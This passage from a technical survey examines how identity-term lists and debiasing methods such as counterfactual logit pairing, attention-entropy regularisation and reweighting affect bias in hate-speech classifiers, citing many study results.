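*AmchiBias* (2026) tested language models for stereotypes about groups in Goa, in English and in Konkani, a local language. In English, all five models favoured caste stereotypes more often than chance, in 53.5% to 67.3% of cases. In Konkani, the figure was 51.5% for one model and about 44% for two others, possibly because Konkani speakers use local names, such as "Bamon" for Brahmin, that the models rarely saw in training. A low bias score may therefore mean that a model doesn't know a group's name. A hate-speech detector with the same gap could also easily miss attacks on the group.

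Researchers looking for local terms now have more data to search. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of resources for Indian languages, lists hate-speech datasets in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu and several other languages, as well as a 2025 dataset on caste.

### Names, dialect and unfamiliar terms

A text can also point to a group without using any word that would normally be on a list. For example, a personal name may suggest someone's religion, caste or ethnicity. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 4,000 online comments and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. Of the comments that a toxicity model flagged with the pronoun, the name or both, it flagged about 10% to 40% with only one of them, depending on the threshold.

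These were names of individuals, so the result doesn't show bias against groups. Some changes are also reasonable, since comparing someone to Hitler is worse than comparing them to Gandhi. But the same test would work with ordinary names common in a particular group.

Names used to test for bias have to suit the place being studied. Bhatt and colleagues measured gender stereotypes in two language models, one of which, MuRIL, was trained on more Indian text. MuRIL seemed the less biased of the two when tested with 300 American names, but tests with 300 Indian names found that it had learned more stereotypes than the other model.

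Dialect can also reveal who wrote a text, even if the text mentions no group. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, ran two BERT classifiers on tweets very likely to be in African American English. In about 6,000 tweets, they replaced swear words and reclaimed slurs with milder words, such as "man" or "people". The share labelled as hate fell from 27.9% to 5.5% with one classifier, and from 2.5% to 1.9% with the other, which was trained on different tweets.

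Grammatical features such as "ain't" made little difference, so vocabulary seems to have been the main problem. However, the tweets had no human labels, and some may have been hateful. More recently, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, one of the Detoxify models, gave text in African American English an average "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high as it gave text in standard American English.

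An identity-term list can't correct this bias, because there is no group name to penalise or swap. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) make this point in *The Authors Matter*. They trained a classifier on tweets deliberately skewed so that most examples by white authors were hateful and most by other authors were not. It then wrongly flagged 80% of harmless tweets by white authors and 2% of those by others. These figures show how strong the effect can be, but they don't describe ordinary classifiers.

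Even human annotators can miss a reference to a group. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, searched comments from Borkan and colleagues' dataset using a knowledge graph, a database of how concepts are related. The graph covers more than 14,000 concepts related to gender and sexuality, including slang. Among 18,948 comments that annotators had not marked as mentioning either subject, they found 575 (3%) that seemed to do so. One comment was about gender dysphoria, the distress that many transgender people experience, but none of its ten annotators saw a link to LGBT people.

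The 3% is a rough estimate. The researchers counted a group as mentioned only if at least half of the annotators agreed, so their "missed" comments include one containing "gay" that four out of ten annotators had marked. The search also picked out "unfit to serve" because "serve" was slightly more common in comments about gender and sexuality. They don't report checking all 575 by hand. Still, the "gender dysphoria" example shows that human labels can miss the same groups that a word list misses.

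Some writers deliberately avoid familiar group names. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) replaced words for Jews with antisemitic codes in 89 openly antisemitic texts, and an automated scoring service gave most of the altered texts lower toxicity scores. A list of ordinary group names would not include such codes, so a test based on it could not detect this weakness.

### Finding what is missing

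The most direct way to find missing words is to start from the classifier's scores instead of a list. Ghosh and colleagues did this with 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. Their method has five steps:

1. Score a large number of posts from each country.
2. Find words that are unusually common in the posts with high scores, and more common in one country's high-scoring posts than in those of the others.
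3. Put each word into a set of sentences that range from friendly to hostile, and record how the scores change. The researchers used 33 sentences.
4. Group the words that change the scores in similar ways.
5. Ask people from the country how offensive each word is.

For India, this method produced 666 words. One group of words, including "muslim", "hindu" and "feminist", raised Perspective's scores most for sentences that were neither clearly friendly nor clearly hostile. Indian raters found these words no more offensive than another group of words that barely affected the scores. The method also identified local insults that Perspective scored too low, such as "presstitutes" for journalists.

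Local raters are essential, because outsiders can misjudge a word. In Nigeria, raters found the corresponding group of words more offensive than the researchers had expected. Local raters may not represent everyone, however. Ghosh and colleagues warn that their raters in India probably included too many middle-class and upper-caste people. They also stress that finding no biased words does not prove a model is unbiased.

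A smaller team can look for simpler signs that its list is incomplete.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| People say that a comment mentions a group, but it contains no listed word | Read a sample of these comments and collect the words they use |
| After correction, the classifier still flags harmless posts that contain no listed word | Hide one word at a time to see which of them raises the score |
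| Listed words are much rarer in posts from one country or language | Ask local speakers which groups and names are missing |
| The list has "Muslim" but not "Muslims", or a noun but not its adjective | Search the data for plurals, other endings and common misspellings |
| A new or local name hardly changes any score | Check whether the model knows the word |

For the last check, a team can use the procedure from *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), in which researchers asked a language model to explain new Chinese words and people judged whether each explanation captured the new meaning. This works only with a model that can write answers. With an ordinary classifier, a team can compare the results for clearly hateful sentences containing the new name with the results for the same sentences containing a familiar one.

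Identity swaps can also hide a problem if every replacement is a group of the same kind. If a classifier treats every religion as a sign of toxicity, swapping "Muslim" for "Jewish" will change little. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) compared several ways of changing a text that mentions a group. Swapping terms lowered Perspective's toxicity scores by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.17 for removing the reference and 0.15 for having a language model rewrite the text. Testers should therefore include a version that names no group, such as one with "people" or "person".

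A team that already has a corrected classifier can repeat Attanasio and colleagues' deletion test for each group. The team removes every word for one group from the list, retrains the classifier and measures the errors for that group. If those errors rise sharply, groups that were never on the list are probably at risk too. The team needs to train each version several times because the results varied considerably in the original test.

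A random sample can also put a rough upper limit on how common a problem is. Suppose a team reads a random 300 harmless posts that its classifier wrongly flagged and finds none that mention an unlisted group. If 1% of all wrongly flagged posts mentioned one, the chance of finding none would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the true share is probably below 1%. This assumes that the readers would recognise every group. The sample can also miss small communities, because posts about them may make up far less than 1% of the wrongly flagged posts even if the classifier flags almost everything written about them. The team needs to collect posts from these communities and have members read them.

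## Checking whether listed words can be treated alike

Even a list that covers every group can cause mistakes, because the methods that use it treat the listed words as interchangeable and as having only one meaning each. A penalty pushes all the words towards the same weight, and an identity swap replaces one name with another as if the new one always fit the sentence.

### One word, several meanings

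"Black", "straight" and "old" also have meanings unrelated to identity, so a team that adds harmless sentences containing "black" to its classifier's training data may add sentences about black cars rather than Black people.

Slurs can also have unrelated meanings. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked members of targeted communities to judge texts containing slurs. One text was a tweet about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used a British slang word for cigarettes that is also an anti-gay slur. Perspective's identity-attack score for the tweet was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it if its author belonged to the targeted group.

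*TIDE* (2023) tries to solve this problem with a much larger list and some attention to context. The list has 15,123 English entries, while HolisticBias has 594 terms. But about 10,000 of the entries combine a term with a word for a person, and the paper gives three different counts of the basic terms, from 1,277 to 1,565. More than 90% of the entries concern race, nationality or ethnicity. The rest cover religion, gender and sexuality but not age or disability, so the list does not help resolve ambiguous words such as "old" or "blind".

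The researchers built a program that finds the listed terms in a text and analyses the grammar. It keeps a term that modifies a word for a person, as in "black woman", and discards one that modifies something else, as in "black car". One version uses a list to recognise words for people, and another measures how close a word's meaning is to "person" or "thing". The researchers also trained a separate model to recognise identity terms from examples.

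They compared the results with crowd workers' labels on Civil Comments. The table shows the errors for race, nationality and ethnicity.

| Method | Wrong matches | Missed mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Match any string of letters, even inside a longer word | 24,665 | 10 |
| Match whole words by their dictionary form | 4,079 | 32 |
| Whole words, filtered with a list of words for people | 2,764 | 586 |
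| Whole words, filtered by closeness to "person" | 3,309 | 570 |
| Trained model | 3,421 | 38 |

Most of the improvement came from matching whole words. The first filter then removed about a third of the remaining wrong matches but missed 554 more mentions, perhaps because phrases such as "black church" concern a group without naming a person. Across all three kinds of group, the trained model had an F1 of 91.9%, compared with 91.1% for plain whole-word matching. *TIDE* therefore recommends plain matching with a thorough list as the most practical choice, although this leaves much of the double-meaning problem unsolved.

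The researchers also showed the program's suggestions to people labelling identity terms. Agreement between labellers rose from 0.40 to 0.76 with plain matching, and to 0.63 with the context filter. People who see the same suggestions may agree simply because they accept them, so the increase is weak evidence that the labels improved.

The gains for classifiers were small. The researchers trained toxicity models with a penalty for changing their scores when an identity term was deleted, then counted how often deletion still changed the label. Compared with the uncorrected model, this happened 0.37 percentage points more often with a short keyword list and 0.08 points more often with the large list, so neither correction helped overall by this measure. For terms for gay people, however, the large list reduced label changes by 0.74 points and the short one by 0.30.

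### When the name is the insult

In "That's so gay", the identity term is the only sign of an insult. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their penalty, which pushes the term's weight to zero, makes such a sentence harder to catch. The penalty barely raised the number of missed toxic comments overall, but many toxic comments that contain "gay" probably contain other abuse too, so it could easily have caused more misses among the few that don't without changing the overall number much.

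Garg, Perot and colleagues looked at individual comments. They trained a convolutional network with a method called counterfactual logit pairing, which penalises the difference between a model's scores for a comment and for an identity swap of it:

$$L=L_{\text{error}}+\lambda\,|g(x)-g(x')|$$

Here $g$ is the model's raw score, $x$ is the comment, $x'$ is the swapped version and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With the strongest penalty, the model missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary model had missed.

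One of the researchers then marked the comments where swapping one name for another could change the correct label. The researchers call these cases asymmetric counterfactuals. They made up 27 of the 83 new misses and none of the 20 new catches. This is one person's judgement on a small sample, but it suggests that about a third of the new misses came from treating names as interchangeable when they weren't.

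Toxic templates usually contain other abuse, so a test for this problem needs real comments in which the name itself is the insult. A team can then measure how many of these comments the classifier flags before and after correction.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs cause the opposite problem, because a word that is usually strong evidence of hate appears in a harmless post. Leaving slurs off a list, as Kennedy and colleagues did, lets a classifier keep treating them as evidence of hate but doesn't directly help people who use the words about themselves.

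Dixon and colleagues list "queer" as an identity term. In HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues include it both as a hateful slur and as a reclaimed one, so no single weight for the word can suit all three uses.

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on reclaimed slurs. They made 109 templates from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and filled them with slurs for LGBTQ+ people. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each sentence would be harmful if written by a member of the targeted group, and if written by someone outside it.

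The models did worst on sentences with signs that their author belonged to the targeted group, scoring an F1 of at most 0.24. The researchers had deliberately made the test hard by choosing tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic. Harmful sentences were also probably rare among those with such signs, which tends to lower F1. Asking the models to reason step by step about the author's identity helped only a little.

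Even members of a targeted group often disagree about these words. Chance and colleagues collected 21 sets of annotations covering three slurs, one used against black people, one against gay people and one against women, with 100 texts for each slur. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would produce, agreement was at most 0.33 on every question. It was between 0.05 and 0.18 on the question of which kind of reclaimed use, if any, a text contained. The annotators came from networks for AI researchers, so they don't represent their communities, but they disagreed despite being fairly similar to one another.

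The three slurs also differed from one another. The table shows the average gap between Perspective's score for a text and the share of annotators who would report it, grouped by who they were told to assume wrote it.

| Slur used against | Author in the group | Author outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Gay people | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For the anti-black slur, Perspective's scores were close to the annotators' judgements only when the writer was not black. Perspective gave every text containing that slur a score of at least 0.40. For the slur against women, its scores matched the annotators' judgements slightly better when the writer was a woman, possibly because the word has become common in everyday speech.

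MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition, asked teams to detect reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained one model to predict whether a tweet's author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, then passed what it had learned to a second model that classified the slur as reclaimed or not. In Italian and Spanish, this did about as well as an ordinary BERT-based model. Another entry, *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), notes that reclaimed uses were far less common in the data than other uses, and that people reclaim slurs differently across languages and cultures.

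It therefore makes sense to keep slurs in a separate list and use that list only for testing. Several members of each community should label the examples, and where their labels differ, the team should keep them all rather than reduce them to one.

### Different names for the same people

A word's tone can depend on whether it is used as an adjective or a noun. "Gay people" is neutral, while "the gays" often isn't. In *Illegal is not a Noun*, Palmer, Robinson and Phillips (2017) studied 2,113 uses of "female", "gay", "illegal" and "poor", mostly from the internet. A linguist judged that about 67% of the 1,649 noun uses expressed contempt, while 99% of the 410 adjective uses did not.

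The second figure is higher than it would be in ordinary writing, because the researchers had searched for contemptuous uses on topics such as immigration and anti-feminism. The judgement was also partly subjective, since the first linguist marked 54 of 121 examples as contemptuous and another marked 84. Even so, the difference between nouns and adjectives is large enough to matter for a list.

Kennedy and colleagues' list includes both "black" and "blacks", so their penalty discourages reliance on either, although the noun may be useful evidence of hostility. *TIDE* matches words by dictionary form, so it also counts "gays" and "gay" as the same term. But a team can't treat every noun as a warning, since "Muslims" and "Jews" are ordinary names. Palmer, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *COLD*, trained an offensive-language classifier on each of five datasets and found that most versions did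 poorly on both contemptuous nouns and reclaimed slurs.

Two names can also refer to the same people but express different attitudes. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, point out that common language models mix what a word refers to and its tone in one vector. They trained a network to separate the two. "Immigrants" and "aliens" moved closer together in the vectors for what words refer to and further apart in the vectors for tone. An identity-term list does not make this distinction unless its makers record tone. The *TIDE* list records it by marking 216 entries as possibly insulting and 124 of those as neutral in some uses.

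The wording used to name a group can change a test result considerably. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with 56 phrases for disabled people. On average, a toxicity model's scores rose by 0.007 for phrases that American guidelines recommend, such as "a person with depression", and by 0.057 for phrases that the guidelines advise against, such as "an insane person".

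Some of that difference may be reasonable, because the discouraged phrases can be insulting. A test that used only those phrases would overstate the bias against disabled people in general. The average effect for recommended phrases is small, but some of them have large effects. Perspective gave "I am a person with mental illness" a score of 0.62, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a tall person" 0.03. Testers should compare phrases with a similar tone and report the result for each one.

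### When a swap changes the meaning

A swap can also turn a harmless comment into a hateful one. Garg and colleagues give the example of "black power", a slogan of the civil rights era, which becomes "white power", a racist slogan. Requiring equal scores for such pairs, or for stereotypes about only one group, can hurt the more vulnerable group.

They expected few asymmetric pairs among harmless comments, so they applied their penalty only to harmless comments. It still affected toxic comments, where the average difference in score between swapped versions fell from 0.241 to 0.029, almost as far as when they penalised every comment. The training had made the vectors for different names very similar, so the model could no longer distinguish the names in any comment.

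Equal scores also did not mean equal error rates. With the strongest penalty, the share of harmless comments the model passed varied less between names (the average difference fell from 0.084 to 0.041), but the share of toxic comments it caught varied more (the average difference grew from 0.082 to 0.112). A model can also give two sentences the same score and be wrong about both. The ordinary model gave "Some people are gay" 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02, while a model trained with a placeholder gave both 0.61 and would flag both harmless sentences at a threshold of 0.5.

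In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) tried to remove misleading swaps. For example, a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries keeps its meaning if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but not with "women". They used 77 identity terms and kept a swap only if GPT-2 assigned the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original, a rule Bauer and colleagues later applied to Dutch. A sentence linking Muslims to terrorism should be less likely with most other groups, so the filter should discard those swaps.

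To check GPT-2's ratings, three of the researchers read 500 posts in which it had rated the original name most likely. They correctly guessed the missing name from four options 75% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so the filter seems to detect wording tied to one group. But when they chose which of two swaps better preserved a post's meaning, their choice matched GPT-2's only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rule also probably disfavours rare names, because they make any sentence less likely, so it may reject "bisexual" in place of "gay" even where the swap makes sense.

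They then used the remaining swaps for counterfactual logit pairing on BERT. The next table gives results for models trained on Gab. The swap gap is the sum of the differences in raw score when one name replaces another.

| Version of BERT | F1 | Swap gap, neutral templates | Swap gap, stereotyped sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.3 | 1.99 | 2.22 |
| All swaps of harmless posts | 70.0 | 1.98 | 0.76 |
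| Swaps that pass the filter | 73.3 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The filter avoided the loss in F1 and, unlike the other method, reduced the gap on neutral templates. On Stormfront, it raised F1 from 78.5 to 82.0 and more than halved both gaps.

The last column, which shows the gap on stereotyped sentences, is harder to interpret. The gap fell by two thirds, which the researchers count as an improvement, but the filter was meant to let a classifier react differently when a stereotype targets a particular group. The model may have learned to treat the names alike everywhere, as Garg and colleagues' model did. The filter produces better training examples, but this test doesn't show that it preserves the classifier's sensitivity to stereotypes.

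### Hate differs by target

If names were interchangeable, a classifier trained to detect hate against one group should detect it against others. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, using posts from four datasets. They sorted hateful posts by target group and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each group separately. The harmless posts used for each group either had no labelled target or concerned that group. The table gives F1 scores for five of the ten groups.

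| Trained on hate against | Black people | Jews | Muslims and Arabs | LGBTQ+ people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 78.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 23.9 | 28.6 |
| Jews | 21.2 | 79.9 | 25.5 | 17.7 | 14.3 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 38.6 | 57.3 | 77.0 | 28.0 | 30.1 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 22.2 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 72.4 | 29.1 |
| Women | 48.5 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 57.3 | 70.1 |

About 30% of the posts in each test set were hateful, so flagging every post would give an F1 of about 46. Most of the scores for a new group are below that. The training sets ranged from 5,080 posts for Jews to 27,960 for women. This variation in size may explain some of the differences between rows, though Yoder and colleagues doubt that it had a large effect.

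The kind of group attacked affected the models' scores more than the group's social power did. A model trained on hate about race and ethnicity scored 73.7 on hate about religion but 41.8 on hate about gender and sexuality. The 73.7 may be somewhat inflated, because posts that attacked a group for both its race or ethnicity and its religion counted in both sets. A model trained on hate against marginalised groups scored 61.3 on hate against dominant groups, such as men and white people. This was slightly better than the 57.9 scored by a model trained on hate against dominant groups.

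Transfer is poor partly because hate against each group has its own vocabulary. "Oven" and "gas" were typical of hate against Jews, "bomb" of hate against Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" of hate against LGBTQ+ people. Replacing "Jews" with "women" in a post about gas chambers would produce a sentence that few people write, and a classifier would learn little about misogyny from it. Identity swaps therefore can't replace real examples of hate against each group.

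Classifiers can also do worse on new data for reasons other than a change of target. In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (2025), Parent, Georgiades and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on a dataset of tweets about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women. The dataset's creators had searched for sentences in which a group's name was the subject of a negative verb, such as "Muslims bungle everything". Parent, Georgiades and colleagues then tested the classifiers on tweets from another dataset, which had more varied sentences and covered more groups.

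| Classifier | F1, same dataset | F1, new dataset | F1, new dataset, original groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 58.3 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 52.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 65.3 |

Limiting the hateful test examples to the original groups recovered about 25% of the drop for the first classifier, 5% for the second and 45% for the third. Parent and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the narrow sentence pattern. Adding a fifth of the new dataset to the training data raised F1 to between 64.5 and 71.4.

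That second result doesn't prove sentence structure was responsible. The datasets also had different annotators and possibly different definitions of hate, and examples from the new dataset would help with those differences too. The researchers left out large language models because the test tweets might have been in the models' training data, so the sizes of the drops may not apply to newer systems. Still, a team whose classifier fails on new data should not assume that unfamiliar groups are the reason before comparing results for familiar groups in the old and new data.

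### What harm a measure stands for

The tests so far assume that a difference between names is bad. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) object that researchers often don't explain why. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software, including 17 on hate-speech detection. About a third gave no moral reason for their work, focusing on concerns such as accuracy, and 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. Thirty papers were motivated in part by unfair access to resources or opportunities, but only four proposed ways to measure or reduce it.

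"Language (Technology) is Power" recommends that researchers state which system behaviour is harmful, how and to whom, draw on studies of language and social hierarchy, and work with the people affected. It also notes that "racial bias" can refer either to what a text says about a group or to how software treats authors from that group. Bias against a dialect is of the second kind, and an identity-term list can miss it.

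The objection applies to swap gaps. A large gap between "black power" and "white power" is desirable, while a small gap on a stereotype may mean that a classifier misses abuse. You can't tell from the size of a gap alone whether the classifier is at fault, or whether a website deletes posts as a result.

Still, a narrow measure can reveal a real error. Garg and colleagues say only that theirs will surface "a subset of problematic issues", and readers don't need a theory of social hierarchy to see that "Some people are gay" should not score 0.98 for toxicity. It is reasonable to use the measure to find mistakes, but not to declare a classifier fair or to rank two classifiers whose remaining gaps may come from different kinds of sentences.

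Hutchinson and colleagues use a narrow measure and explain how the scores can cause harm. Like Dixon and colleagues, they consider websites that delete high-scoring comments and websites that review comments in order of score. They add that deletion would mean other readers see fewer mentions of disability. A site that instead asks people to reconsider a comment before posting it may tell someone describing their own disability that their words are offensive.

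## Reducing the bias without a list

A list can leave out a group or lump together words that need different treatment. Entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR; Attanasio et al., 2022) avoids both problems in training because it applies to every word. It rests on the idea that BERT is most likely to learn a crude rule about a word, such as "gay means hate", when it makes little use of the surrounding words.

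### Attention and its spread

BERT recomputes each word's vector as a mixture of information from all the words in the text. The shares in the mixture are called attention weights. For word $i$, the weight on word $j$ is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the model computes from the two words. The weights for each word add up to 1. The standard BERT model has 12 layers, and each layer computes 12 separate sets of weights, called heads.

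Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread:

$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$$

Suppose the sentence is "Some people are gay", and the word $i$ is "gay". The weights below are invented.

| Attention from "gay" | "Some" | "people" | "are" | "gay" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

In the narrow case, where one word has a weight of 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each, the entropy is −(0.85 × ln 0.85 + 3 × 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.59. In the even case, where all four words have a weight of 0.25, it is −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39, the highest value possible with four words.

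EAR averages the weights over the heads in a layer, computes the entropy for each word, averages over the $n$ words and adds up the layers. It then subtracts the total from the training error, so that broader attention lowers the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{error}}-\alpha\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $\alpha$ is the strength. No word gets special treatment, and the formula doesn't use the label.

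The published version has one more step, which makes its effect much weaker than the example suggests. Before computing the entropy, it converts the averaged weights into a new set of shares:

$$b_{ij}=\frac{e^{\bar a_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{\bar a_{im}}}$$

Because the averaged weights $\bar a_{ij}$ all lie between 0 and 1, this step flattens them. The narrow case in the table now has an entropy of 1.31 instead of 0.59, against 1.39 for the even case. In a text of 50 words, the entropies of the narrowest and broadest possible attention differ by only about 0.02 per layer. The example in the team's code package, *Entropy-based Attention Regularization*, uses a strength of 0.01. Over 12 layers, the extra term can then change the loss by at most about 0.002, whereas the ordinary error is 0.11 even when the model gives the correct label a 90% probability. The term therefore has only a weak influence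 on training, though it can still affect which settings the network ends up with when several fit the labels equally well.

A model can also attend broadly and still use context poorly. Entropy describes where the vector for "gay" gets its information, not how much the final layer relies on that vector. If all four words in the example attended evenly to one another, a quarter of every word's mixture would come from "gay", and the classifier could detect that word from any of them. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023) instead addresses gender bias by adjusting a model's attention after training, which takes much less computation than training with an extra term.

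### Results on three datasets

Attanasio and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with EAR on English tweets and Italian texts labelled for misogyny, and on tweets that attack many kinds of groups. They report that the models matched or beat the best earlier methods, both at detecting hate and on measures of bias.

Kennedy and colleagues' penalty made detection much worse on the real English tweets, though, so beating it there is only weak evidence that EAR works. The comparison with plain BERT matters more.

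EAR did not solve the problem in Italian, where its template AUCs stayed worse than chance, like those of every other model.

EAR has a clearer advantage over the penalty in training time. Ten training runs took 22 hours with EAR, 72 with the penalty and 7 with ordinary training. EAR uses attention weights that BERT already computes, whereas the penalty requires the model to score many altered copies of each text.

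The evaluation still needs a list, because the template sentences contained only listed terms. EAR may well help groups that nobody thought to list, which is its main appeal, but these templates can't show whether it does.

### A later test

Wang and colleagues included EAR, under the name "attention entropy", in their 2025 comparison. They wrote their own version and applied it to BERT and RoBERTa. They trained each model in two ways, on comments about one kind of group (race, gender or religion) and on comments about all three, and tested it on each kind. For each dataset, this gives 12 comparisons between EAR and ordinary training. The table shows how many of these found less bias with EAR.

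| Measure | Civil Comments | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Individual unfairness (change in confidence after an identity swap) | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

EAR reduced bias in 32 of 72 comparisons, about what one would expect from a method with no consistent effect. On Civil Comments, it did worse on individual unfairness than any other correction the researchers tried on these models. For race, it lowered the average from 3.2 percentage points to 3.0 in BERT but raised it from 2.6 to 3.8 in RoBERTa. Accuracy always stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary training, so EAR did little harm to detection.

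The one encouraging pattern, smaller gaps in false negatives on Civil Comments, did not recur on Jigsaw. However, the Jigsaw gaps are less reliable because the test sets were much smaller.

The advantage that Attanasio and colleagues reported therefore did not hold in this test, but the conditions differed. Attanasio and colleagues used small misogyny datasets that concerned a single group, while Wang and colleagues studied only familiar groups, for which a list is easy to write. A team that fears it has missed a group might still try EAR, but should measure whether it works.

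Methods that used group names did better in the same comparison, but none improved every measure. Training on identity swaps reduced individual unfairness in all 24 cases, partly because that measure also consists of swaps, but it made other gaps worse. For race in Civil Comments, BERT's gap in false positive rates grew from 0.5 points to 5.9, and its gap in false negative rates from 10.0 to 18.5. Penalties on attention to group names were among the more reliable methods, which suggests that attention is useful for reducing bias if the words to target are specified during training. But the researchers had tuned those penalties for fairness, so the comparison with EAR is not entirely even.

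### Reading a list off the trained model

EAR's entropy measure can also help find suspicious words. After training, a program runs the model on the texts, averages the entropy of each word's attention over the word's occurrences and ranks the words from lowest to highest average. The model uses the least context to process the words at the top. Unlike Kennedy and colleagues' ranking by weight, this one doesn't depend on whether a word makes a text look hateful.

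A person has to read the ranking, because it also includes ordinary words such as "trying". Attanasio and colleagues warn against treating such a list as complete, and it can miss terms for several reasons. In a set of 4,000 tweets, their 1% cutoff excludes any word found in 40 or fewer. A group's name has no entropy to measure if it never appears in the data. A name that attends broadly to its neighbours would look safe even if it raises every score.

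A different automatic list made a classifier perform worse when nobody checked the words on it. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) had a program pick out words strongly associated with comments about a particular group, then hid those words from the classifier. The program's 751 words included "muslim", "mosque" and "quran", but also "world", "religious" and "europe". The classifier's F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.55. In the original version of this method, people had checked the top 200 words by hand.

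### Weighting examples

Zhang and colleagues weight each comment by $Q(y)/P(y\mid z)$. They say their method needs nothing extra "apart from a pre-defined set of demographic identity-terms".

The justification is a short piece of algebra. Let $P$ describe the skewed data and $Q$ an ideal dataset in which toxicity is unrelated to the group named. Here $x$ is a comment, $z$ its identity information and $y$ its label. If the skew depends only on $y$ and $z$, then comments with the same label and identity information are alike in both datasets, and

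$$\frac{Q(x,y,z)}{P(x,y,z)}=\frac{Q(y,z)}{P(y,z)}=\frac{Q(y)\,Q(z)}{P(y\mid z)\,P(z)}=\frac{Q(y)}{P(y\mid z)}$$

The last step assumes that each group is mentioned equally often in both datasets. Multiplying each comment's error by this ratio makes the average error in the skewed data equal to that in the ideal data. If the assumptions hold, a model trained with the weights should therefore learn what it would have learned from the ideal data.

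The next table compares the weights with Dixon and colleagues' added passages, on the same Wikipedia comments and with the same type of network.

| Training | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | Summed false positive gaps | Summed false negative gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.41 | 3.67 |
| Added passages | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.29 | 3.07 |
| Weights | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.80 | 2.49 |

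The false positive sums in the first two rows are exactly a tenth of those Dixon and colleagues printed, which supports the guess that the original sums combined ten training runs. The weights reduced the average false positive gap over 50 terms from about 15 points to just under 10. This was slightly better than the result with the added passages, and it required no new text.

The weights did less well on a smaller set of tweets labelled for sexism. They reduced the false positive gaps there too, but AUC on real tweets fell from 0.920 to 0.897 with the weights and to 0.911 with gender swaps. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to removing a bias that the test tweets share. That is plausible, but any loss on real data could be excused in the same way.

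For the Wikipedia comments, this method used Dixon and colleagues' list of terms twice. The terms and the length of each comment served as the identity information, and the templates contained the same terms. For a larger dataset, the researchers took the identity information from crowd workers' labels instead. This removes the need to match words but still limits the method to the groups on the labelling form.

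Wang and colleagues tested a method with a similar aim, balancing toxic and harmless examples within each group, but did not test these weights. Balancing reduced individual unfairness in 7 of 12 comparisons on Civil Comments and 9 of 12 on Jigsaw, more consistently than EAR but much less consistently than the identity swaps.

### Adversarial correction

Another approach tries to remove information about groups from the model's internal representation of a text. In adversarial correction, two classifiers share one encoder, the part of the network that turns a text into vectors. One predicts whether the text is toxic, and the other, the adversary, predicts which group it mentions. The adversary learns in the usual way, but training adjusts the encoder in the direction that makes the adversary worse:

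$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{tox}}}{\partial \theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{id}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

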